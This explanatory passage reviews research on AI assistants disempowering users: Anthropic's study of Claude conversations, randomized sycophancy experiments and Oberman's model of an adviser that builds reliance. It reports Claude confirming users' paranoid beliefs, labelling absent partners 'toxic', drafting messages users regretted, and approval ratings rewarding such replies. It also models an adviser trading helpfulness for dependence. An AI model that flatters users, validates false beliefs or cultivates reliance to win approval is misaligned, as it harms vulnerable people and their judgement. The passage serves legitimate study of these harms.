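About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day at these rates, about 76,000 would involve severe potential for distorted beliefs and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user.

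The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment. The figure was about 5% for health and also for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

The rates for severe cases are rough estimates. To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations for all seven qualities. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe".

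Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140, which is roughly 1% of those that passed the first screen. If Opus wrongly rated 1 in 100 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone could account for the whole figure, and a check on 50 conversations cannot rule that out. The first screen also missed cases. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

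### Messages that people regretted

When Claude distorted people's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them and rarely by making things up. In some severe cases, users said relatives or intelligence services were watching them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users treated each reply as proof and built on it. In conversations about relationships, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. It also wrote complete romantic messages, which users appeared to send with few changes, and gave instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours".

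Anthropic stresses that these users took an active part and were not passively manipulated. They asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me", and Claude obliged. Anthropic expects reducing sycophancy to help but not to be enough, because people can also hand over their judgement to an assistant that does not flatter them.

Some conversations showed evidence of actual harm. In 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users regretted something they had done under Claude's influence. In one group of about 50 cases, Claude had drafted or coached messages that users sent to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. The users later wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

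These people had asked for help with the messages and could have changed or discarded them, but they still did not endorse the result. The true number is probably higher, because the study could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it.

### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied changes over time using 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025.

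That was shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise took several months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it. Personal topics also became more common, but flagged conversations became more common within those topics too. Signs of vulnerability rose as well, perhaps because users had grown more comfortable confiding in Claude or because different people were giving ratings.

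The rise could also partly reflect a change in which conversations users rate. Suppose that in one month users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 300 are complaints about faulty code and 20 have disempowerment potential. If better models eliminate 200 of the complaints, the same 20 conversations make up 2.5% of the ratings instead of 2%. Sharma and colleagues think several causes probably contributed, but they do not estimate how much each mattered.

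### What the thumbs-up ratings can show

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of rated conversations. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, for every kind of distortion. A developer who trained directly on these ratings might therefore reward Claude for taking over people's judgement, much as training on ratings may have rewarded GPT-4o for flattery.

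The pattern changed when there were signs of actual harm. Users who regretted an action gave far fewer thumbs-up than average, while those who had acted on a false belief still gave more. This looks like a clear example of recorded approval diverging from considered approval, since only the users who had recognised the problem disapproved, but the definitions partly guarantee the result. An action counted as distorted only if the user expressed regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to rate it highly. One sign of an adopted belief was a remark such as "you've opened my eyes", which usually comes from a satisfied user.

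Timing could also partly explain the higher ratings for flagged conversations. Approval of all conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025, while flagged conversations were becoming more common. Suppose users approve of 75% of all conversations in the first half of a period and 83% in the second, and rate flagged conversations no differently from the rest. If 2% of conversations are flagged in the first half and 6% in the second, flagged conversations will have an approval rate of 81% over the whole period, compared with 79% for all conversations, a 2-point gap due to timing alone. The researchers found the same pattern within every topic, but they do not describe comparing ratings within each month.

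Many flagged conversations also ran to dozens of exchanges, and people who dislike an assistant's answers seldom stay that long. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it is unclear which reply prompted it. Most importantly, nobody knows how the same person would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the last two limits, but argue that if users had noticed and disliked the potential for disempowerment, their ratings should have shown it. That is reasonable, and the ratings are good evidence that users did not generally object at the time, but they are much weaker evidence that users preferred to be disempowered.

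### What a preference model rewards

A separate test compared different replies to the same message. Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user invites the assistant to take over, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each one, and Opus judged which were disempowering. A preference model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless then chose the best of up to 32 replies.

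Choosing from more answers did not substantially change how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The preference model sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer, but had no strong overall tendency either way. Training a model to score well on it would therefore probably not make the problem much worse on such prompts, but would not correct it either.

In one example, a tired user who has a report due and has not eaten by 1 pm asks Claude to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other gives similar advice but adds that the user knows their own situation better and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first answer 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, judges would choose the first about 73% of the time.

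The first answer does no obvious harm. The user asked for a decision, the advice is sensible, and returning a small choice to someone who can't think clearly may not help them. In another example, a divorcing father whose daughter is crying in her room asks what to do that night. The answer that Opus classed as disempowering tells him to comfort her and let the homework go, and urges him to find a therapist. He might well endorse that advice years later.

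Sharma and colleagues accept that their findings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Their grader was also noisy, and sometimes rated answers with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained with a preference model that rewarded such phrases would learn to sound respectful of people's autonomy, which could make people feel they have more say without changing who makes the decision.

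### Comparing assistants at random

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned people to four versions of an assistant based on GPT-5.4-mini, so differences in ratings cannot come from who chose to use each version. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, two had instructions to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and in the other, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

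A separate test measured whether the assistants kept their answers when a user repeatedly challenged them. The accurate version scored 81.9%, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

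This supports the worry that assistants get lower ratings for resisting their users, but gives no sign that they get higher ratings for extra flattery. Nor does it show that the agreeable versions left users worse off, since the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. The stakes may have been too low for such harm to appear. For personal disputes, Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

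Anthropic has since tried to reduce sycophancy in this kind of advice. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An AI grader found sycophancy in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't.

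Anthropic wrote artificial relationship conversations that reproduced this pressure and trained new models on them. Another copy of Claude scored the answers against Anthropic's written principles, so the training signal did not depend on whether a user was pleased. In a test that continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also changed other things between the two models, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from this training.

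### An adviser whose influence grows

The Claude study treated each conversation separately, so it could not observe a person gradually coming to rely on the assistant. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models that process mathematically. In its example, a driver asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later, the driver follows every turn and could not reconstruct the route alone.

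The model represents reliance by ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each message changes it:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. In each round the adviser can give its most helpful answer, for which η is zero, or a slightly less useful one that builds dependence and lowers immediate approval by c. But people who already defer to the adviser question it less, so Oberman assumes their approval is higher by α × ε. The adviser maximises total approval, with each later round counting γ times as much as the one before.

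Building dependence is therefore an investment, and it pays only if the adviser is patient enough:

γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

Suppose c = 0.1, α = 1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, so the threshold is about 0.91. The adviser has γ = 0.95, and the user starts with no reliance. Building dependence in the first round lowers approval by 0.1 in that round and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains total 0.097 after discounting, so the adviser gives its best answers. In a session of 16 rounds, they total 0.102, so it starts to build dependence. If the relationship has no end, it builds dependence for 64 rounds, until the user follows its advice about 47% of the time. That share approaches 100% as γ approaches 1.

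An adviser that is safe in short sessions can therefore be unsafe in long ones, and a check at launch would not reveal this. At launch the user ignores the adviser, so no single message can do much, and the later messages that build reliance may look equally harmless. Oberman proves that no such check can guarantee a useful limit on the eventual loss of control unless it accounts for how far ahead the adviser plans.

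An enforced cap on ε limits how much control the person can lose, but the adviser may still have a reason to build reliance up to the cap. Wiping the adviser's influence often enough, for instance by erasing its memory, removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither safeguard reverses decisions the person has already made on bad advice, and both would restrict a helpful adviser too.

Oberman counts a loss of control even if the adviser is kind, because the person could not resist if that changed. Sharma and colleagues would not call the driver disempowered as long as the routes were good and suited the driver's aims. The two studies therefore measure different things, and one measure could rise without the other.

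The model uses no data, and its results depend on strong assumptions. Reliance grows with the adviser's efforts to build it, regardless of the quality of the advice, so users never learn to distrust a bad adviser. Users either follow the advice or do what they would have done anyway, and never use it to form a plan of their own. Their preferences stay fixed, so the model leaves out the kind of influence Carroll and colleagues studied.

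The adviser also has to plan across many rounds. Training that rates one reply at a time gives later rounds no weight, so in this model it would favour the helpful answer. But this depends on c being positive, meaning that users slightly mark down replies that build dependence. The ratings of Claude don't rule out that users mark them up. If they do, even an adviser that plans only for the next rating would have a reason to build dependence.
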